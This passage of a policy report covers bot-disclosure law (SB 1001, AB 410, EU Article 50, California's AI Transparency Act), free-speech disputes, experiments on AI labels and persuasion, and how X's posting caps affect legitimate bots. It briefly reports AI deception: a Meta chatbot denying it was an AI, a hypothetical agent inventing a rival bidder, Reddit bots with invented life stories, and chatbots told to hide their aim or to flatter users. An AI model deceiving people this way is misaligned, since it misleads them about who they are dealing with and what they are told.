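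The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially all". If software writes 95 of an account's 100 posts, a court might well call it a bot, but at 60 it probably wouldn't. An operator can weaken the case by writing some of the posts by hand. The statute also defines "person" to include corporations and governments. Read literally, this means a company's automated posts are the result of a "person", so the account is not a bot. A court would probably reject this reading because it would exempt many of the commercial bots the law is meant to cover.

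It is also unclear how much deception a prosecutor has to prove. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, which generally favours the law, notes that the wording could require intent to hide the automation alone, or intent to deceive people about the content as well. Suppose a bot poses as a human shopper and recommends a vitamin, giving its true price and ingredients. On the first reading, the operator has broken the law. On the second, the case depends on whether pretending to be a shopper counts as content.

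SB 1001's ban covers bots on any public-facing website or app, including a forum with 5,000 members. The statute uses the figure of 10 million monthly US visitors only to define an "online platform", a term that appears only in an exemption for platforms' service providers. The law firm Perkins Coie also reads the threshold as part of the exemption, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes the law as limited to platforms with at least that many visitors. Perkins Coie adds that operators often can't tell whether they are talking to someone in California, which gives a cautious company a reason to label its bots for everybody.

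Because of the exemption, X has no duty under SB 1001 to find bots, label them or offer operators a label to use. The original bill would have given platforms such duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) describes a version that required them to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and report regularly to the state's Attorney General. Legislators dropped these requirements, so the law relies on operators to label their own bots.

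### Four test cases

Suppose software runs an account that poses as a retired nurse and sends people to an online shop that takes their money and ships nothing. This account meets every condition of California's SB 1001. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam account on Twitter as an example of a bot. But selling goods that don't exist is fraud whoever writes the posts, so the law adds little to what prosecutors could already do. It may also miss scams that don't involve a sale, such as the "nurse" asking for a gift of money to pay for an operation.

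California's law covers a political bot that poses as a neighbour and tells Californians the wrong date for an election, if a prosecutor can prove intent. A bot that argues for a candidate is a harder case, because its arguments may be opinions or even true, and the only deception may be about who is speaking. A bot that argues about immigration or a foreign war with no election in view probably isn't trying to influence a vote. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit would probably have escaped the law because they sold nothing and did not campaign for anyone.

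The law is poorly suited to AI agents. Suppose Ana lets an agent run her account while she travels, and it sells her bicycle to a man who thinks he is dealing with her. If she wrote most of the account's earlier posts, the account may not be a bot, though the statute doesn't specify a period over which to count. If the agent has always run the account, it is a bot, but an accurate description of the bicycle doesn't deceive the buyer about the content. If the agent invents a rival bidder to raise the price, it deceives the buyer, but the law covers only knowing deception, and Ana may not have known.

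The law doesn't cover a person who spends all day pasting ChatGPT's replies into a forum, even if the replies are false and advertise a product, because the account isn't automated. For the same reason, it wouldn't cover the hybrid campaigns that Schroeder and colleagues expect.

### No known cases in seven years

SB 1001 names no agency to enforce it, sets no penalty and gives deceived users no right to sue, as the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (2019) pointed out. Lawyers expected cases to be brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Perkins Coie puts the penalty under that law at up to $2,500 per violation, and Davis Wright Tremaine thought private plaintiffs might try to use it too. Stricke (2020), in *People v. Robots*, described how such cases could work, judged commercial ones the most likely to succeed, and recommended adding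 an explicit enforcement provision.

No enforcement action or judgment under the law appears to have been reported in the more than seven years since it took effect. A complaint or settlement could have gone unnoticed, but a successful case would have been the first of its kind, so lawyers who follow this law would probably have written about it.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that the law had no effect, since some businesses may have labelled their chatbots to be safe. It does mean that operators who ignore the law have had little to fear. Even rare penalties could change that. Suppose a court counted every post as a violation. A seller who earns 5 cents per fake comment would lose all of that revenue, on average, if one comment in 50,000 led to the maximum penalty:

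$2,500 / 50,000 = $0.05.

To bring a case, a prosecutor has to identify the operator, show that software runs the account and prove what the operator intended. Stricke discusses the First Amendment limits on using a subpoena to unmask an anonymous defendant. If the operator is abroad, a California court may have no practical way to collect a penalty.

Goldman (2025), in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, describes a related dispute over "professional chatters", people hired to impersonate OnlyFans creators and persuade users to spend more. The court dismissed the claim. SB 1001 would not have covered the chatters because they were human, although customers who think they are talking to a particular creator are deceived whether a human or a bot is replying. Goldman expects many more lawsuits as AI takes over such conversations.

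### What AB 410 would have changed

AB 410, a bill that Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have made violations much easier to prove. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) describes the version that reached the Senate. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it

- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person,
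- answered truthfully if the person later asked, and
- did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot.

These duties would have applied whatever the bot was for, so a prosecutor would not have needed to show that it was meant to influence a sale or a vote, or to deceive anyone about the content of its messages. The duty to answer truthfully would also have covered bots that carry a label but deny being an AI when asked. The committee cites a test in which the magazine WIRED asked Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI. Max replied that it was "the real deal", although a notice in the chat attributed its messages to AI. The notice might be enough to protect Meta under SB 1001, but Max's answer would have broken AB 410's rules.

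The bill authorised the Attorney General and local public prosecutors to seek court orders and penalties of $1,000 per violation. That is less than the $2,500 already available under the Unfair Competition Law, so the bill would have helped prosecutors mainly by giving them less to prove.

In other respects AB 410 was narrower than SB 1001, covering only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human and whose output came substantially from generative AI. A spammer's thousand accounts posting the same few fixed sentences would no longer have counted as bots. *Bots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that Wilson also agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight. That might again have exempted the Zurich accounts, because a researcher read every comment before it was posted, but Ana's agent would have had to tell the buyer it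 was a bot.

AB 410 would also have repealed the exemption for platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that a platform would have to label the bots it used. The bill's duties fell on whoever used a bot, so it did not require platforms to find other people's bots.

The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2, and Microsoft supported it. It then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025) still listed it there in late August 2026. The two-year legislative session has since ended, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). AB 410 therefore appears to have died without a full Senate vote, leaving SB 1001 unchanged.

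### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of California's limit to sales and votes. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, even though the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The business federation FEDIL lists the main duties:

- **Conversations:** people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
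- **Hidden marks:** synthetic text, images, video and audio must carry a mark that software can read.
- **Visible labels:** deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest must carry a label.

The first two duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or person that develops the system, and the third falls on whoever uses it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks to systems already on the market in August. The duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes had no grace period, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

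Article 50 would treat several of the test cases differently. A political reply bot that uses a language model has to be identifiable as AI whether or not an election is near, and so does Ana's agent. When the European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned AI agents as well as chatbots. If Ana uses a company's agent, the company has to build in the disclosure, which is more practical than relying on every owner to remember it.

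This works less well against a determined operator. Someone who builds a reply bot from a downloaded model, as Olejnik did for his experiment, would probably count as its provider, so the duty to disclose the bot would fall on the person who wants to hide it.

A person who pastes AI text into a post may not need a visible label, even on a subject of public interest. The software vendor Usercentrics says an exemption applies where a human reviews AI-assisted content before publication. The text might still carry the model's hidden mark, if the mark survives copying and editing, but readers would not know about it unless the platform checked for it and told them.

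Article 50 has applied for only four months, so its enforcement record can't yet show much.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI-generated images, video and audio, so it does not identify bots that post only text. The legislature passed it in 2024. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that the legislature then moved its start from January to August 2026. Less than two months after the act took effect, another law, SB 1000, rewrote much of it.

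California requires AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in content that gives their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Providers must also offer a free tool that can read the disclosure. SB 1000 extended these duties to providers with fewer than a million monthly users, but removed the requirement to offer users a visible label, so someone scrolling through a feed won't see the disclosure unless the platform displays it. Starting in January 2027, large platforms must detect and show standard data about where content came from, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025).

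Unlike SB 1001, the Act names its enforcers and sets its own penalty. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, which predates SB 1000, puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A provider that left out the disclosure for 30 days could owe $150,000.

The Act also addresses people who alter a licensed model so that it no longer adds the disclosure. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to look for such changes, and they are unlikely to notice an anonymous operator with a private copy of a model.

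The rules therefore differ in whether they label the speaker or the material:

| Rule | What it identifies | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | The account, if it deceives people about a sale or vote | The person using the bot | In force since July 2019 |
| AB 410 | The account or application, if it could pass for human | The person using the bot | Appears to have died in committee |
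| Article 50, conversations | The AI system a person is dealing with | The provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, marks and labels | Content, including text | The provider for hidden marks, the user for visible labels | In force, with the grace period for older systems over since 2 December |
| AI Transparency Act | Images, video and audio | The provider, and large platforms from January 2027 | In force since August 2026, amended in September |

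Unlike an account label, a content label can stay with a picture when a person reposts it. But an account label also covers the bot's likes, follows and template-written posts, which contain no AI-generated content to mark. Reddit's "[App]" label is an account label, though it comes from company policy rather than law.

### The free-speech dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from laws that force them to speak as well as from laws that silence them, and a law requiring bot labels forces speech. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) find three problems with such a requirement, though they acknowledge that it at first seems harmless because it neither censors the bot nor reveals who runs it.

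One objection is that a rule for every bot would cover jokes, research and art as well as the scams and election interference that worry legislators. Some artists use bots because the audience can't tell whether a person is writing, and a label would spoil the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay adds that a definition based on automation alone could cover scheduled posts, or software that turns a disabled person's speech into text. It describes SB 1001 as a possible template because the law is limited to sales and votes.

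This objection returned when AB 410 dropped the limit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had also opposed the broad first version of SB 1001, argued that requiring labels on all bots would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human or a machine, whatever the subject. It added that AB 410 would let a bot say anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and that courts tend to uphold disclosure rules because they are less burdensome than restrictions.

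The committee also argued that a language model's words may not be anyone's protected speech, because the model can produce sentences that nobody chose or foresaw. A bot with prewritten answers, by contrast, delivers its programmer's message. The committee cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no free-speech rights of its own, but that restrictions on it may violate people's rights.

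But the committee conceded that someone can tune a bot so closely to their own views that restricting it would affect their speech. A propagandist could script a bot's opinions as closely as Olejnik scripted his personas. The more carefully an operator controls what a bot says, the stronger the operator's free-speech claim, so the argument that the bot's words belong to nobody is weakest against a well-planned influence campaign.

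Lamo and Calo's second concern is anonymity. An activist who writes under a pseudonym and is accused of being a bot may have to reveal her identity to prove that she isn't. That could endanger her if she lives under a repressive government or is hiding from a violent former partner. The risk depends on how many people are wrongly accused. The account-history detector discussed earlier wrongly flagged about 5% of the people in its test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 500,000 people on a platform with 10 million human users. SB 1001 limits this danger by not requiring platforms to label anyone. Personhood credentials could reduce it further by letting the activist prove she is human without giving her name.

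The third problem is that governments and companies could reuse a labelling system for censorship. The first version of SB 1001 would have required platforms to decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove a reported account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares this to US copyright law, under which platforms often comply with absurd removal requests because refusing is riskier. People who disliked an activist could have reported her account as a bot, and the platform would have had little reason to defend her. Even a label can lead to removal if the platform bans bots.

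Dropping that procedure made SB 1001 safer for legitimate users but much harder to enforce. The intent requirement and the limit to sales and votes involve the same trade-off. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review article, suggests that transparency rules alone may be inadequate in the long term. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 1001 is constitutional, perhaps because nobody has tried to enforce it.

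### Could a law set the posting cap?

X chose its own cap of 50 posts a day, which the First Amendment doesn't prevent because it restricts governments rather than private companies. If a law required X to adopt the same cap, both X and its users could challenge it.

The platform's argument would draw on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial decisions, even when algorithms carry them out.

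X could argue that how much to publish from each account is an editorial decision too. The state could answer that a numerical limit has nothing to do with what anyone says. X's explanation of its cap might help the state, because X says its limits keep the service reliable, which sounds more like a technical reason than an editorial one. *Moody* did not concern posting caps, and no court seems to have applied it to them, so either side could win.

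Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the protection may weaken when an AI system makes the decisions, because it is then less clear that a person chose to express anything. A cap of 50 picked by X's managers would still be a human decision, but X's claim to protection might be weaker if it let a language model set a different limit for each account.

Users could separately argue that a legal cap on posts limits how much they can say. Courts can uphold rules on the time, place or manner of speech if the rules are narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave people other good ways to communicate. A cap of 50 posts a day for everyone would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored, because it would restrict a person who comments all day on a local flood but still let an operator with 200 accounts post 10,000 times a day.

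States can regulate some aspects of platform design. California's SB 976 restricts addictive feeds and notifications for children, and the state Attorney General's office reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of it take effect. Unlike that law, a posting cap would limit what adults can say.

A legislature might do better with a cap on bots that run without human oversight, because the argument that nobody chose the words is strongest for them. Platforms would then have to identify those accounts, and anyone capped by mistake would, like the activist, have to prove that she is human.

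## Do bot labels change what people believe or do?

In recent experiments, people who knew that an AI had written an argument were usually about as persuaded as people who didn't. Labels matter more when people decide whether to buy from a bot or cooperate with one. But a label helps only if the bot's operator applies it, and deceptive operators have the most reason not to.

### Labelled arguments are about as persuasive

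In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, according to the 2025 preprint. The researchers randomly split participants into three groups. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told another that a policy expert had written it, and told the third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

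The messages shifted views by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label shifted 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the messages' effect, so the study rules out a large reduction but not a small one. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

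Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human-expert label, by about 3 points. However, a labelling law would normally leave human posts unlabelled, so the comparison with no label is more relevant. A bigger limitation is that the phrase "expert AI model" makes the AI sound more credible. A plain bot label might reduce people's response more.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

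| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it (97.8%). But at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, realised they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore caution that their result doesn't settle whether labels help in a feed, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post. In the American study, most participants hadn't guessed that an AI wrote the messages, and the label still made no clear difference.

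Disclosing the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect. Requiring this disclosure could be a better rule for campaigns that comply with the law, but it relies on operators to describe their purpose honestly.

Labels also did little in a study of personal advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. The banners above the chat ranged from "This chatbot is AI, not human" to a warning about the harm that flattery can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot more than they changed its influence, which was measured by asking participants whether they felt they were in the right and whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

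### Disclosed bots sell less and get less cooperation

Two experiments from 2019 found much larger effects. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said it was a bot before the conversation began, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

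Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and had shorter calls. They thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities had not changed. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later and among customers with more experience of AI. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same disclosure might reduce sales less today.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game earns more in a single round by betraying the other, but both earn more by cooperating than by betraying each other. The researchers truthfully told about half the participants whether their partner was a human or a bot, and lied to the rest.

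People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. Some of these "bots" were really people, so the drop came from the label and not just from how bots played. A bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a human did, but disclosing that it was a bot removed that advantage. Playing 50 rounds didn't remove the prejudice. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human didn't help either.

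People react similarly to language models. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues with more than 3,000 people and five economic games. Participants trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, even though its choices tended to be generous.

### Trust in the speaker and the force of an argument

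A bot label can lower trust in a speaker without weakening the speaker's argument. If a message explains why importing medicines would make them cheaper, readers can judge the reasons no matter who wrote them. Trust in the speaker matters much more when a customer on the phone has to rely on what the caller knows, or when a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to guess what the other player will do next.

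In one experiment that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

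The 2024 review also describes an experiment with a conflicting result, in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily match its effect on opinions, so they measured support before and after the message.

A picture's credibility depends more on its origin than an argument's does. A photograph of a flood is evidence because a camera was there, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. These effects are modest but fairly consistent. Labels on text can also have some effect on belief.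 *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults but had limited other effects.

A label should weaken a bot's invented life story as much as it weakens a picture. Labeling the Zurich accounts on Reddit would not have changed their general arguments, but readers would have known that the personal experiences were false. The experiments above didn't test this kind of post. In their preprint, Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to make messages less persuasive when AI writes in a more personal, human-sounding style.

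### What happens when the account carries the label?

Most of these studies labelled a message or a conversation, whereas Reddit and X label bot accounts. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing account labels. From April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers gave Reddit users small awards from accounts that looked either human or plainly automated. The bot's messages began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or said they had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received no award.

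Recipients were significantly more likely to reply privately to the account that appeared human than to the bot. But awards from either kind of account did not make people post more. Recipients of the bot's lottery award posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons.

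An account label may therefore discourage people from starting a conversation, which would hinder an agent that persuades through long exchanges. This result is weaker evidence about beliefs, because neither account argued for anything. The bot also identified itself in its name, picture and message, whereas a small platform tag such as "[App]" might be easier to miss.

### Honest operators label and deceptive ones don't

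In all these experiments, the researchers chose who saw a label. On real platforms, a bot's operator often decides whether to label it, and operators with something to hide will tend not to.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, and 60 of the bots carry labels. The other 40 are among the 940 unlabelled accounts, so the share of unlabelled accounts that are bots is

40 / 940 = 4.3%.

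Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and 60 of those bots are labelled. Labelling cuts the share of bots among unlabelled accounts from 10% to 4.3%, so a reader who assumes that an unlabelled account belongs to a person is right more often than before. But the labelled bots are likely to be weather feeds, translators and others that deceived nobody. If the other 40 are the deceptive ones, their share of unlabelled accounts rises from 4.0% to 4.3%, because labelling removes only honest bots from that group.

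Bots' share of unlabelled posts can be much higher than their share of unlabelled accounts. If the 40 hidden bots each post 50 times a day and the 900 people each post twice, the bots write 2,000 of the 3,800 unlabelled posts, or 53%.

Labelling can also cost an honest operator money. If a sales bot loses four fifths of its sales when it discloses that it is a bot, its operator has a reason to stop disclosing it. If the operators of 20 labelled bots removed their labels, 60 of 960 unlabelled accounts would be bots, or 6.3%. Legal duties to label, such as the EU's, counteract this incentive only for operators whom regulators can find. Hutchinson reports that Facebook penalises non-disclosure by limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content it detects.

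### Do readers trust unlabelled accounts too much?

Research on fact-checking has found that when only some false stories carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more credible. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. By analogy, someone who sees a bot label on a few accounts might conclude that all the rest are people.

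The closest test with AI labels used images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts. Half had AI-generated images, half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made true claims. A control group saw no labels. The others learned that the platform used a system to label images that might be AI-generated.

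The labels helped slightly with the posts they were meant for, false claims with AI images. Participants rejected these 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But people who saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made images and to doubt true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, apparently because they treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true.

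For one group, the researchers deliberately got a third of the labelling decisions wrong. Participants still relied on the labels, so AI images left unlabelled gained some credibility. The effects were small, and a survey that tells people to look for false claims isn't much like scrolling through a feed.

Evidence from text is less worrying. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by humans. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that this earlier study did not find that labels changed how people judged unlabelled headlines.

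None of these studies measured trust in unlabelled accounts on a platform where some bots carry labels. Such trust may already be high. In the economic games that Petrova describes, participants who were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved just as they did with a person. If social media users do the same, they already treat an unlabelled bot as they would a person, and labels on other accounts can't add much to their trust in it.

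Partial labelling may also increase distrust of labelled bots. The EEG paper describes an experiment in which researchers showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and presented some as the work of AI. People trusted those profiles less only if they believed the set included both AI and human profiles. Almost every social feed is such a mixture, so labelled bots could lose more trust there than where everything is automated.

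### Labels that the platform applies itself

A platform that detects AI use and adds the label itself doesn't have to rely on operators' honesty. X was testing such labels in November 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, showed examples at a conference in New York. The new labels explain how a creator used AI in a post and why X flagged it. Creators can dispute a label, and X hopes to use their feedback to improve its detection. O'Herlihy said X had come to rely more on automatic tagging because it is much faster.

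In the example of 1,000 accounts, suppose the platform found and labelled 28 of the 40 hidden bots without labelling any people by mistake. Only 12 of the remaining 912 unlabelled accounts, or 1.3%, would then be bots. Voluntary labels can't achieve that, because the operators of those 28 bots didn't want a label.

In its test, X labels AI content rather than automated accounts. It does not appear to have published an error rate or any measurement of how the labels affect readers.

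The 12 bots that a detector misses may also benefit from it, because readers who know that X checks posts could assume that an unlabeled post has passed, as the participants in the image study seem to have done. The explanations give an honest creator a fair chance to object, but they also help a deceptive operator work out what gave the bot away.

### Which harms can labels reduce?

Labels most clearly affect whether people know who is speaking. In the American policy study, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, though their opinions shifted just as much. For someone who confides in a stranger online, knowing whether the stranger is a bot may matter more than any change in persuasion.

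Labels could also reduce false impressions of support. If 20 accounts praise a supplement and all carry bot labels, a reader can leave them out when estimating how many customers liked it. These experiments don't show whether readers would do this, because they measured reactions to individual messages or partners, not estimates of how many people hold a view. A label that named the operator would help more, since it would show that the same operator ran all 20 accounts. But someone using bots to fake support has a strong incentive to avoid both kinds of label.

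Labels do little to stop automated posts from crowding out other posts, because a labelled post takes up as much of the feed as an unlabelled one. People were somewhat less willing to share AI images that were labelled, so labels might slightly reduce how far such posts spread. A larger reduction would require the platform to act on the label, for example by letting users hide automated accounts, as Wikipedia does with bot edits.

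## What do these measures cost legitimate users?

Rules meant for spammers also affect people who post a lot, run useful bots, lack identity documents or write with AI help. The harm ranges from a few refused posts to a stolen passport scan. Outsiders can't tell how often this harm occurs, because platforms publish how many bots they remove but rarely how many people they block by mistake.

### People who post a lot

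X's cap on free accounts (50 posts and 200 replies a day) soon affected people as well as bots. heise online's *X*, a German news report, mentions several users who had already reached the limit. The technology site PiunikaWeb found many complaints from people who ran out of posts before the day ended. *X now limits free users to 50 posts a day* (2026) suggests the cap could seriously affect sports fans, fan communities and pop-culture commentators. None of these reports gives the number of users affected.

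Most heavy users probably never come close to the cap of 1,500 tweets a month. According to a Pew Research Center study summarised by Poynter (2019), the most active tenth of American Twitter users wrote about 80% of the tweets from US users, but typically only 138 a month each. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found that in the summer of 2021 the most active quarter posted a median of 65 times a month, and that only 14% of those posts were original tweets, which suggests roughly nine original tweets a month.

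Monthly figures don't show busy days, though, and neither study reports how many people ever post more than 50 times in one day. Suppose a football fan comments on a three-hour broadcast every two minutes and posts nothing else that month. She averages three posts a day, but she reaches the cap after 100 minutes and can't comment on the rest. X could accommodate her by allowing 1,500 posts a month instead of 50 a day, but a spammer whose account X removes after two days could then publish 1,500 posts instead of 100.

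X's half-hourly limits may stop people before they reach the daily limit. If X divides the daily limit evenly, a free account gets about one post per half hour, though the figure may be higher. Roboin's *Is X preventing your posts?* (2026) describes users whom X blocked from posting after a few posts in a day. A half-hourly limit could explain that, but so could a fault in the app, which may have saved many copies of the refused posts as drafts.

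Cubbins collected complaints from long-standing, very active X users who had seen the message "This request looks like it might be automated". The message is more than ten years old, but far more people seemed to be getting it in spring 2026. The complaints come from Reddit and X, so they don't show how common the problem is, and some of the people complaining may have been running scripts.

Paying did not reliably help. PiunikaWeb notes that Premium subscribers got the same message, and heise online points out that the cheapest subscription, at €3.50 a month, comes without a checkmark, so its buyers may still count as unverified. Free users may also see the message when they reach the cap, so they can't tell whether to wait until tomorrow, subscribe, or complain about a mistake.

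### Weather warnings, subway alerts and the 2023 price list

In spring 2023 Twitter ended most free access to its API, including for operators of useful bots. NBC Chicago reported that free accounts were limited to 1,500 automated tweets a month, or about 50 a day, while $100 a month bought up to 50,000 and packages for large organisations cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

The US National Weather Service's office in Wilmington, Ohio, had posted automatic alerts since 2014. During a deadly tornado outbreak in 2019, its account urged people to take shelter. Axios' *Twitter changes curbs automated Central Ohio weather alerts* (2023) reports that the office stopped posting automatic warnings because of a new limit of 50 automated posts a day. Forecasters could still post by hand, but a spokesperson, Susan Buchanan, said this would take minutes when seconds could make the difference between life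 and death. The limit is high enough for a quiet day, but a severe outbreak can produce dozens of warnings and advisories, so the limit restricts the bot when people most need it.

If NBC Chicago's figures are right, a $100 subscription would have been enough for a local office. But Axios reported a minimum of $42,000 a month for businesses that wanted more than 50 automated tweets a day, and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, estimated that its bill could reach $50,000 a month. Public agencies may have struggled to work out what they would owe.

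The MTA stopped posting service alerts to its million followers on Twitter on 27 April 2023. The MTA (2023) said it did not pay technology platforms to publish service information and could no longer count on Twitter to be reliable. Twitter had told the Weather Service it planned no exceptions, according to WISH-TV's *National Weather Service warns Twitter limits will slow delivery*. But five days after the MTA left, Twitter restored free access for government and "publicly owned" services that post weather, transport and emergency alerts, according to Ortutay's (2023) *Elon Musk reverses course on charging governments $50,000*. Gizmodo's *NYC Subway Resumes Twitter Alerts* reported that the MTA came back that week. A volunteer whose bot had 2,000 followers would have had much less influence over Twitter.

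Even with the exemption, limits interrupted emergency information at least twice more. In July 2023, British Columbia's road-condition account hit a temporary limit during a weekend of wildfire evacuations, according to the Prince George Citizen's *B.C. government hit tweet limit amid wildfire evacuations*. On 1 January 2024, after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the west coast of Japan, X stopped the disaster-alert app NERV from posting further updates. NERV's Japanese account had a paid checkmark, but bulk posting through the API reportedly cost $5,000 a month, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk’s X blocked natural disaster warning, information account*. X registered NERV as a "Public Utility" the same day, and automatic posting resumed by 21:00.

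X changed its prices again in February 2026. Only public-utility apps still get free access, and X gave other active users of the free plan a one-time $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). On its current price list, X charges 1.5 cents for a post, 20 cents for a post with a link, and 1 cent for a "summoned" post, presumably a reply to someone who has called on the bot. The effect on a bot without an exemption depends heavily on what it posts:

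| Bot | Posts a day | Cost a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| River levels, without links | 50 | $0.75 | $274 |
| News headlines, each with a link | 50 | $10 | $3,650 |

The $10 voucher would keep the news bot running for one day. A bot that translates posts on request would presumably owe 1 cent per translation, the same fee as in the earlier example.

X's API fee falls mainly on operators who follow the rules, because spammers can avoid it by having software operate the website instead. X forbids this but doesn't charge for it. A spammer who sent 10,000 posts a day through the API would pay X $150, compared with the $3.40 that accounts and text cost in the earlier example.

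### Research on bots

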